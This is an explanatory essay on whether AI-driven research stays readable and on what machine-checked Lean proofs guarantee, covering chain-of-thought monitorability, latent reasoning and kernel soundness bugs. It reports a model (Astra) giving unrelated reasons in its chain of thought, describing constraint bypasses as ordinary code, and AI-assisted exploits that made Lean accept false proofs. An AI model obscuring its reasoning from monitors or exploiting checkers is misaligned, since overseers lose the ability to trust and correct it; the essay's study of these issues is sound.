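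The style of the reasoning can drift over many rounds of training because no reward corrects it. If a private shorthand makes correct answers even slightly more likely, training will favour it. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model, which slows the drift but doesn't measure whether anyone can follow the text.

The AI model R1-Zero improved its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the model's original training text, which was mainly in English and Chinese.

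DeepSeek decided against having another neural network grade the reasoning, partly because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit weaknesses in its grader (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Instead, the company trained a successor, DeepSeek-R1, which started from thousands of readable examples and earned an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance, according to the DeepSeek paper quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), but the company accepted this to make the reasoning more readable.

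The finished R1 still scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, better than R1-Zero's 71.0, because the rest of the added training helped. So making the reasoning readable lowered performance only slightly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* asks whether a model could do better still by reasoning in any language, including computer code, and translating at the end. The user would get a readable answer, but would have to trust that the translation matched the original reasoning.

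### The missing steps in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

By 2026 researchers were more worried about missing text than about strange text. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell from the chain of thought what a model did. Monitorability differs slightly from legibility, which is how easily a human reader or a weaker AI system can follow and check a text. A legible text can still leave out what the overseer needs to know.

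OpenAI gave Astra tasks and used its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a monitor to answer questions about what Astra had done. Some tasks contained a hint, and Sol had to judge whether the hint had affected the answer. Others could be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematical problem that needs a particular theorem, and Sol had to identify the steps Astra had taken. The score is how often the monitor spots something that is there, multiplied by how often it correctly reports that nothing is, so a monitor that always answers yes scores zero. One that spots 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

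Judged by its chain of thought alone, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length. Wording had a smaller effect. When a coding task had no legitimate solution, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way of organising code. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", but does not take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

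In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave an apparently unrelated reason in its chain of thought. Anyone could have read that text without learning how Astra reached its answer. Yet Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so the final answers became more informative even as the chain of thought became less informative.

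Astra also depends less on written notes. When OpenAI prevented it from writing any, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the next best model succeeded one time in five (odds of 1 to 4), Astra's odds would be 8.6 to 4, a success rate of about 68 per cent.

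The text may be shorter for a harmless reason. Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, compares Astra to a well-prepared student who uses less scratch paper in an exam because she makes fewer false starts. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needs 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar results, and doubts that this makes Sol much less interpretable. He may well be right about the cause, but a weaker student often needs the steps that a strong student skips. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning can score well on existing measures of legibility if it is coherent line by line, even if it has gaps that only a strong model could fill.

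This matters for research because the chain of thought might contain information that the Navier–Stokes manuscript lacked, such as which ideas failed and which estimates were difficult. Readers can recover less of that information when a model writes less as it works.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, which is measured by lower perplexity. Developers already want lower perplexity, so they would get this effect without seeking it. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some monitoring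 tests.

### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it as text. Critics often call the result "neuralese". Developers would want it because those numbers can hold far more information than a token. To produce a token, a model represents the text so far as lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a stack of layers. At the top, it chooses one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. That choice conveys about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 64,000. The model can still consult the numbers it stored for earlier tokens, but it normally has to put a conclusion into a token to carry it from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

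*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, describes written reasoning as often redundant and limited to one word at a time. One experimental system, COCONUT, reasons in vectors instead. The survey reports that a single vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once. In a maze, for example, a model reasoning in words would have to explore the left turn and then the right, while a model reasoning in vectors could consider both until one proved a dead end. A person reading the model's output would see only the final route.

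A less radical design, the looped transformer, passes each token through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so it does the computation of 44 layers but stores only half as many. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Raschka stresses that such models can still write a chain of thought, since looping only adds computation before each token. He describes a 2025 experiment in which a model stopped improving on a common-sense test after about eight loops but kept improving at school mathematics and programming with more.

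Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses this technique. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the report when Raschka wrote, but he thought it was very likely true. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is how far a model can reason before it must write something down. GPT-4, from 2023, could not get far, so Astra should still need many written notes to work through a long proof. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), several safety experts said they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

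It is unclear how much looping contributed to Astra's shorter reasoning. Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture, though OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. In an August 2026 experiment that Raschka describes, a small model that fed its final vector into the next step wrote shorter solutions to math problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

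How widely developers adopt looped models will depend partly on how much computing they save. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Raschka's account suggests a smaller benefit, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and mainly saves memory. In a September 2026 study that matched the two designs for computation per token, looping reduced the computing needed for training by an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent. That is still enough to interest a company that spends billions on computing. But a leading model that works through a long proof almost entirely in vectors is still only a forecast.

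### Messages between AI systems

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent one another more than eight messages a second on average, too many for people to follow as they arrived. The number of messages doesn't show whether they were readable.

If training rewards a team of agents for its joint result, their messages can use any wording that helps the team, as with R1-Zero's reasoning. Suppose one agent calls a recurring obstacle "case K" and the others adopt the label. A few thousand messages later, "K fails after the second cut" could be precise to the team but meaningless to anyone else. Human research groups also develop jargon, but they take on students who ask what it means. A team of copies of one model might never have to explain its terms to a newcomer.

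Agents could also communicate without words. Copies of the same model encode information in the same way, so one could in principle send its internal vectors directly to another. Researchers have begun to study this in work such as *Latent collaboration in multi-agent systems*, cited in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026). People would need tools for interpreting the vectors to read these messages. Researchers have used such tools to learn a good deal about how models work, but according to Understanding AI, the tools have yielded few practical techniques for supervising models.

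Researchers could test for drift in communication by giving an outside specialist messages from the first and last days of a long project and seeing whether the later ones are harder to follow. Until someone publishes such a comparison, drift is a plausible prediction with little direct evidence.

Papers could change for similar reasons if AI systems became their main readers. A machine may have little use for an introduction that motivates the problem, and might do better with a structured file of claims, data, code and failed attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* shows what such a record could look like by laying out the development of DeepSeek-R1 as a graph of insights, changes to the idea, drawbacks and failed explorations. The labels are in English, and people might well prefer this graph to an ordinary paper, since ordinary papers often leave out what didn't work. Writing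 for machines would shut people out only if people could no longer understand the labels and connections.

### When code replaces the paper

Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of a research result moving away from human language and notation. He published a four-page note and an archive of about 175,000 files of Lean code. "There is no paper", wrote Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said that he had released only the code because a full written version would be unreadable, and that he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

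The note's plan adapts Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. But he based his account of Claude's part on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He referred doubters to the code, which had become the main product and was more reliable than the prose.

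Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that a traditional paper is also a kind of code, but anyone who works through it line by line should come away with a deep understanding of why the result is true. The computer had followed the code of Alpöge's proof, but Kontorovich had not yet worked through it to gain that understanding.

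Code could become the usual record without anyone deciding that it should. Once Lean has checked a theorem, later proofs can use it by name without anyone reading the original proof. Mathematicians already cite theorems whose proofs they have never studied, but they can normally find a colleague who has. The Lean communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, whereas a readable account may take months to write and will not change whether the proof is certified. If other researchers have already built on the code by then, the author may have little reason to finish the account.

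The size of the code makes the problem look worse than it is, however. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 40 lines a page, that is a drop from 435,000 pages to 1,900, which is still long but no longer absurd, and most of the original was evidently unnecessary. Shorter code can still be harder to read line by line, and 76,000 lines of Lean don't show why the argument works.

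New concepts could be a more lasting obstacle. When mathematicians find an idea useful, they name it and teach it. Lean requires a name for each definition, but it accepts an uninformative one such as "aux_4031". In a chain of twenty definitions where each uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full would take 2¹⁹, or about half a million, copies of the first. People manage such chains by learning what each definition means before moving to the next. AI systems could use aux_4031 in hundreds of proofs without anyone learning why it is useful, even though its exact definition is public.

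Nobody has shown that this is happening. The "Brownian regulator" in one of OpenAI's October papers is at most a possible example.

Outside mathematics, the main record could be a trained network. A network that predicts protein shapes, for example, stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A student can write Newton's second law on one line and apply it to situations Newton never considered. A billion weights might predict better and still contain nothing that a student could write down and use elsewhere. Unlike a line of Lean code, a single weight has no definite meaning on its own. Scientists already use networks like this, but the idea that they would stop looking for the laws behind the predictions is conjecture.

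### What keeps research readable

Models learn from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. This seems to strongly influence the language they use, since R1-Zero had almost no incentive to be readable and still drifted only into a mixture of human languages. The influence may weaken as developers train models on more text that other models wrote.

Customers also want answers they can read, so final products will probably stay readable wherever people pay for them. Customers put much less pressure on companies to keep the reasoning behind those answers readable, because they rarely see it. Raschka notes that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1. Kahn adds that obscure reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. Long written reasoning also costs more. According to Inc. Russia's summary of OpenAI's research,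 a smaller model that writes a lot can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to check, but it needs more computing power.

Formal languages also limit drift. People designed Lean, and if an AI system writing in it quietly changes what a symbol means, the proof will fail. A proof that Lean accepts therefore can't contain a private language, but it may still be badly organised, with definitions that are hard to remember.

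Developers say they want to keep reasoning readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect whether that reasoning can be monitored. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI calls preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought a "core goal" of its research. In the system card, it also promises not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well. But OpenAI gives no figure for the limit and says that monitoring could rely on a model's internal activity instead of its text, so it could keep the promise even if the written reasoning gradually disappeared.

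Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were among three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026. They had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable, and they believe this was connected to their dismissal. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. There was still no binding standard on monitorability at the time.

Some of the lost information may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) tested an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had deteriorated, including one whose reasoning had deteriorated because earlier training compressed it.

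## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Someone who can't follow a model's reasoning or its finished paper can still run a proof checker, as the Lean communities did with Alpöge's code. If the checker accepts a proof, that means the theorem, as stated in Lean, follows from a few basic axioms. How much to trust this result depends on how the checker works and on what people assume without checking when they run it.

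### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text, and many of them refuse to run a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. It treats each statement as a type and each proof of that statement as an object of that type. The statement called False is a type with no objects in it. Checking a proof then means checking that an object has the type its author claims. This link between proofs and programs is called the Curry–Howard correspondence, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, which takes the sum of two even numbers as its example of a fact that needs a proof. In Lean, that fact and its proof could look like this:

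```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m
  rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines contain the statement. Here a and b are natural numbers, ha is the assumption that a = 2k for some k, and hb is the assumption that b = 2m for some m. The third line has the conclusion, that a + b = 2n for some n. After the word "by" come four tactics, which are commands that build the proof:

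- The first "obtain" splits the assumption about a into a number k and the fact, called hk, that a = 2k.
- The second does the same for b and gives m and hm.
- "use k + m" proposes k + m as the number n. It remains to prove that a + b = 2(k + m).
- "rw" replaces a with 2k and b with 2m, then multiplies out the bracket with Nat.mul_add, a fact Lean already has on file. Both sides are now 2k + 2m, and the proof is complete.

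Together the tactics produce a term, which is an expression in Lean's basic language. This term is a function that takes two numbers and evidence that each is even, and returns evidence that their sum is even. For 6 and 10, where k = 3 and m = 5, it returns the number 8 and a proof that 6 + 10 = 2 × 8. The kernel works out the type of this function and compares it with the type in the first three lines.

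If the author had proposed k × m instead of k + m, the last tactic would have failed, because 2k + 2m is not generally equal to 2km. Even if a faulty tactic had reported success, the kernel would have rejected the term because the types did not match. So nobody has to trust the tactics, and an AI system can choose them by guesswork. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who doesn't need to know a company's business to see whether its accounts add up.

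Larger proofs also need definitions of things like prime numbers and the zeta function. Most of these come from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked.

### Why a long or obscure proof is no harder to trust

A referee who judges each step correctly 99.99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of checking 10,000 steps without a mistake. A kernel applies the same rules to every step, so if it applies them correctly, it does so for all 17 million lines. It also does not use explanations or well-chosen names.

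People can therefore check proofs that they don't fully understand. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team led by Johan Commelin that verified Scholze's theorem needed to make only minor corrections, and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called the proof a "thick jungle" that Lean had helped them find their way through.

A proof's length matters slightly if the checker has a flaw. Exploiting a flaw usually takes strange code, which a reader might notice on a single page but would miss in 17 million lines.

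### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof trusts the kernel and the axioms the proof uses. The checking tool Comparator normally permits three axioms, according to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package catalogue. The first, "propext", makes two statements equal if each implies the other. "Quot.sound" lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. "Classical.choice" picks an object from any type that has at least one. Few mathematicians would object to any of these.

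Lean lets authors add their own axioms. Someone could declare an axiom called "shortcut", stating that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and then prove the hypothesis in one line by citing that axiom. The file would compile without a warning. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, so here it would list "shortcut". Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use this command to tell a genuine proof from one that depends on an unproved assumption.

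A more common gap is "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a goal without a proof. People use it for parts they haven't finished. Lean gives a warning and records the gap as a special axiom, so "#print axioms" finds this too. The placeholder can also be useful in a finished project, such as a file from the American Institute of Mathematics that states open problems in Lean, including the Riemann hypothesis, with "sorry" in place of each proof. Another command to look for, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, is "native_decide". It runs a compiled program and accepts the answer, so anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the compiler.

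The build process, which turns the author's files into something the kernel can check, is also a risk. *Lean*, by the system's creator Leo de Moura (2026), explains that Lean is written in Lean itself and is very easy to extend. Authors can include metaprograms, which run while Lean builds the proof. Most are harmless tactics, but a malicious one could tamper with the result. Other parts of Lean can mislead people even when the kernel works properly. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to mark a nonsensical one-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) traces this to a low-level function that cuts up strings of text.

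Hardware can fail as well, but this matters little when many people run the same check on different machines. Someone also has to read and understand the final statement, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass all these checks.

### Buzzard's four questions

In his post of 12 November, on Xena, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about a Lean project before believing it, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

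1. Does the formal statement match the announced theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Compiling the code can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put them in a sandbox, a closed-off area of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

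Comparator deals with the third question. A person writes a short challenge file, which states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of the proof. The AI system's code is the solution file, which that person never has to read. According to the instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports it to a format that other programs can check. It then confirms that everything used in the statement is the same in both files, which would catch a solution that had changed the definition of a prime number. After that, it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel. The user can also turn on nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

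Buzzard pointed out that nobody had yet applied these tests systematically to the papers OpenAI released in October. He had no reason to think any would fail, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could run the tests. But until someone ran them, the presence of Lean code was weaker evidence than it looked, even for the papers whose code stated the main theorem.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

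In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a proof of a false statement. The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 3, for example, gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes De Moura's account of what went wrong. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry". According to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, the exploit needs no added axioms either, so "#print axioms" would not have revealed the problem. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a small proof of False and reported it. Any statement follows from False, so the same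 method could also have proved the conjecture.

The mistake was in how the kernel handled types defined in terms of themselves. A tree, for example, is a node with a list of smaller trees attached. When a new type appears inside another type like this, the kernel replaces the combination (here, "list of trees") with an auxiliary type and checks that instead. Some types have a phantom parameter, which an author must fill in but the type's contents never mention. The kernel dropped the value of this parameter when it made the auxiliary type, so it never checked that value. An author could therefore fill in an expression that made no sense, such as one that treats an object as if it had a different type, and derive False from it.

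Nobody could have done this by accident while writing ordinary Lean, because the software that prepares proofs for the kernel does check the slot. Kumar's code used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura says the bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. His team pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and new versions of Lean followed.

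The bug also affected the tools people use to double-check proofs. It could be exploited even through Comparator, according to the release note from Lean (2026). It was also present in lean4lean, whose developers had copied this part of the original kernel's design. Nanoda did not have the bug, but the disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda because a separate bug made that version wrongly accept the expression that Lean's kernel had failed to check. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggests that the two bugs came to light so close together because models had become good enough to find them.

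Other evidence supports Breitner's explanation. Less than a week before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) repaired a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, although that one did not affect Comparator. Trail of Bits also found its flaw while using GPT-5.6. In a comment quoted by Openwall (2026), de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. People have found similar bugs in many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

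Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when bugs are accidental and independent. If each of two kernels independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular faulty proof, both would accept it only one time in a million. But the chances aren't independent when one checker's design is based on another's, or when someone searches for a faulty proof that both will accept. Reinforcement learning could amount to such a search if it rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof.

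De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that people must keep both programs up to date. They also have to run the second one, because according to Lean's release notes, some kernel bugs can get past Comparator without an external checker such as nanoda. In the sample settings in Comparator's documentation, nanoda is off.

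The Collatz conjecture is famous, and most mathematicians expect it to be true, so a disproof was bound to attract suspicion. It still took three days for someone to isolate the flaw. A false proof of an obscure result that everyone expected to be true might go undetected for much longer.

### Testing the Riemann proof

Alpöge announced his proof eight days after Buzzard's post, and people quickly asked all four questions about it. His theorem used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that others had already written for Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and an isolated rebuild at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched byte for byte, according to Xataka. Comparator confirmed that the code proved the right statement from the three standard axioms.

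Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks there, also tried several other checkers. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Lean4lean accepted all the files, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the amount of computation.

The Lean and Mathlib communities took further precautions against the kind of exploit that Kumar had published. In a joint statement quoted by Mint, they said that the checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, which kept them away from any malicious code in the original files. They added that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Such a guarantee normally still depends on the compiler and the hardware. But a hidden exploit would have had to get past five checkers, including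 at least two that were designed to rule one out. Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at about zero, and there seems to be little reason to disagree.

The Navier–Stokes proof has had less elaborate checks, but de Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran its code through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed.

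### How much mathematics is within reach

Formalising an existing proof used to take specialists years, and AI systems have made it far quicker. One clear example is Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof that the densest way to pack balls in eight-dimensional space is a pattern called the E8 lattice, which fills about 25 per cent of the space.

Viazovska's proof depends on a single function. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that a suitable function gives an upper limit on the density of every possible packing. The function must be zero or negative at every distance of r or more from the origin. Its Fourier transform, which expresses it as a combination of waves, must never be negative, and the two must have the same positive value at the origin. If such a function exists, no packing of equal balls can fill a larger share of space than the volume of one ball of radius r/2. This limit equals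 the density of E8 when r is √2. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function that meets the conditions for this value of r, using highly symmetrical functions called modular forms.

In March 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalise her sphere-packing proof, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. Their team wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the proof into small steps, and gradually translated it into Lean. In February 2026 Gauss, an autoformalisation system made by the company Math, Inc., finished the remaining work in five days, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

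Gauss then formalised the proof for 24 dimensions, where the best arrangement is the Leech lattice. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on both cases, told Scientific American that this time Gauss had no human blueprint, only the paper, which it turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Lichtman (2026) reports in *Scaling up autoformalization* that this took about a week. The speed was not entirely welcome, because Hariharan's team had planned to give part of the eight-dimensional work to a student for an undergraduate thesis. Poiroux admitted that "in the excitement" they had not fully considered the consequences.

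Later projects were much larger. Buzzard had a five-year plan to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and de Moura recalls that he laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help. A few months later, Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days. In November the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines a page. The Lean team's slides also list a project on Mochizuki's disputed theory but do not mark it as complete.

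These projects matter beyond the theorems they check, because later work can reuse their definitions. Alpöge was fortunate that Mathlib already had a definition of the zeta function, but other fields have much less to build on. Buzzard told a Stanford symposium that "an awful lot of mathematics" was missing from formal libraries, The Stanford Daily reports. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom described algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" before his company formalised the Stacks Project. Swaminathan has a product to promote, but Buzzard's examples support him. When Buzzard wrote his post, just stating the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet define some of the objects it involves.

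AI systems can fill these gaps faster than people can inspect the new definitions. Axiom has also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Leaving out one of the 26 groups by mistake would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove, but a definition that let in too many groups would have made it easier to prove.

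## Is the theorem that was proved the theorem that was announced?

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement matches the announced theorem, which is why Buzzard worried about definitions that nobody had read. A project has a faithful statement if its formal theorem means the same as the announced one, and a faithful proof translation if its formal proof uses the same argument as the written proof. It can have either one without the other.

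Fermat's Last Theorem takes only two lines to state in Lean:

```
theorem fermat (n x y z : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

If the author left out hx, the assumption that x is positive, the statement would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. But if the author added an assumption that z is no larger than x, the proof would take one line, because xⁿ + yⁿ is larger than xⁿ, which is at least zⁿ, and Lean would accept the theorem under the name "fermat".

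### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, an AI system receives a faithful statement and a written proof, and must produce a Lean proof of that statement. It succeeds if the code compiles without "sorry" or extra axioms. In the second, it must translate a whole text, preserving the meaning of every definition, lemma and argument. The first task is much easier, and success at it shows only that the theorem is true.

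Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The claim is true, but they supplied a wrong proof. In that proof, −1 is supposedly a double root and 1 a single root, which gives p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is supposedly negative. But at x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square can't be negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x is −1 or more.

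They gave the incorrect proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned code that had the correct roots and compiled. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might conclude that the written proof was sound, although a teacher would have marked that proof wrong.

A correct argument can change in translation too. Another of their examples is the theorem that if A is a symmetric table of numbers, the diagonal entries of A² add up to zero or more. The written proof rotates the coordinates until only the diagonal of A is left, then adds up the squares of those entries. Astra's Lean proof skipped the rotation and added up the squares of all the original entries. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), that gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. Astra's proof is arguably better, but it isn't the one the user asked it to translate.

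### Four derivatives or five

OpenAI describes its Navier–Stokes code as a formalisation of the results in its papers. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the 166-page manuscript and found places where the two differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a torus, a square with its opposite edges joined. An operator N gives the rate at which such a function changes in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). For a function F with an average of zero, N⁻¹F is the function whose rate of change in that direction is F, and the lemma bounds the size of the derivatives of N⁻¹F.

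The argument breaks F into waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant, N multiplies each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so N⁻¹ divides by that number. Because √2 is irrational, the number is zero only when both frequencies are zero, but it can be small. For k = (5, −2) it is about 0.071, and for (12, −5) it is about −0.029, so N⁻¹ makes those waves about 14 and 34 times larger. This enlargement grows no faster than the frequency, so applying N⁻¹ and then taking m derivatives enlarges a wave by at most a constant times the frequency to the power m + 1.

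F has to be smooth enough to offset this. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. The m + 1 powers of |k| cancel part of that, leaving 1/|k|³. The number of waves with a frequency near r is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, the total would behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. This argument therefore requires at least four extra derivatives.

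The paper's lemma requires m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version requires m + 5. The Lean proof uses much the same reasoning with one power to spare, and several other Lean theorems in the project also require the extra derivative. Requiring more of F makes the estimate weaker, so Lean hasn't confirmed the lemma as the paper states it. The mismatch looks harmless, because the paper's reasoning for m + 4 is short and seems sound, and F has derivatives of every order anyway. A later step could in principle depend on the exact number, though.

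The other main example is more serious. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same flow, the paper limits the effect of the difference between their pressures. This limit depends on the size of the difference between their velocities. The corresponding limit in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the argument behind it is substantially different. Where the paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, the Lean proof uses an easier fact, which brings in an extra derivative. A likely reason is that a Lean project needs a formal proof of everything it uses, including results that a paper could just cite, so an AI system has good reason to look for a route that needs less background.

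Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal because he believes the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

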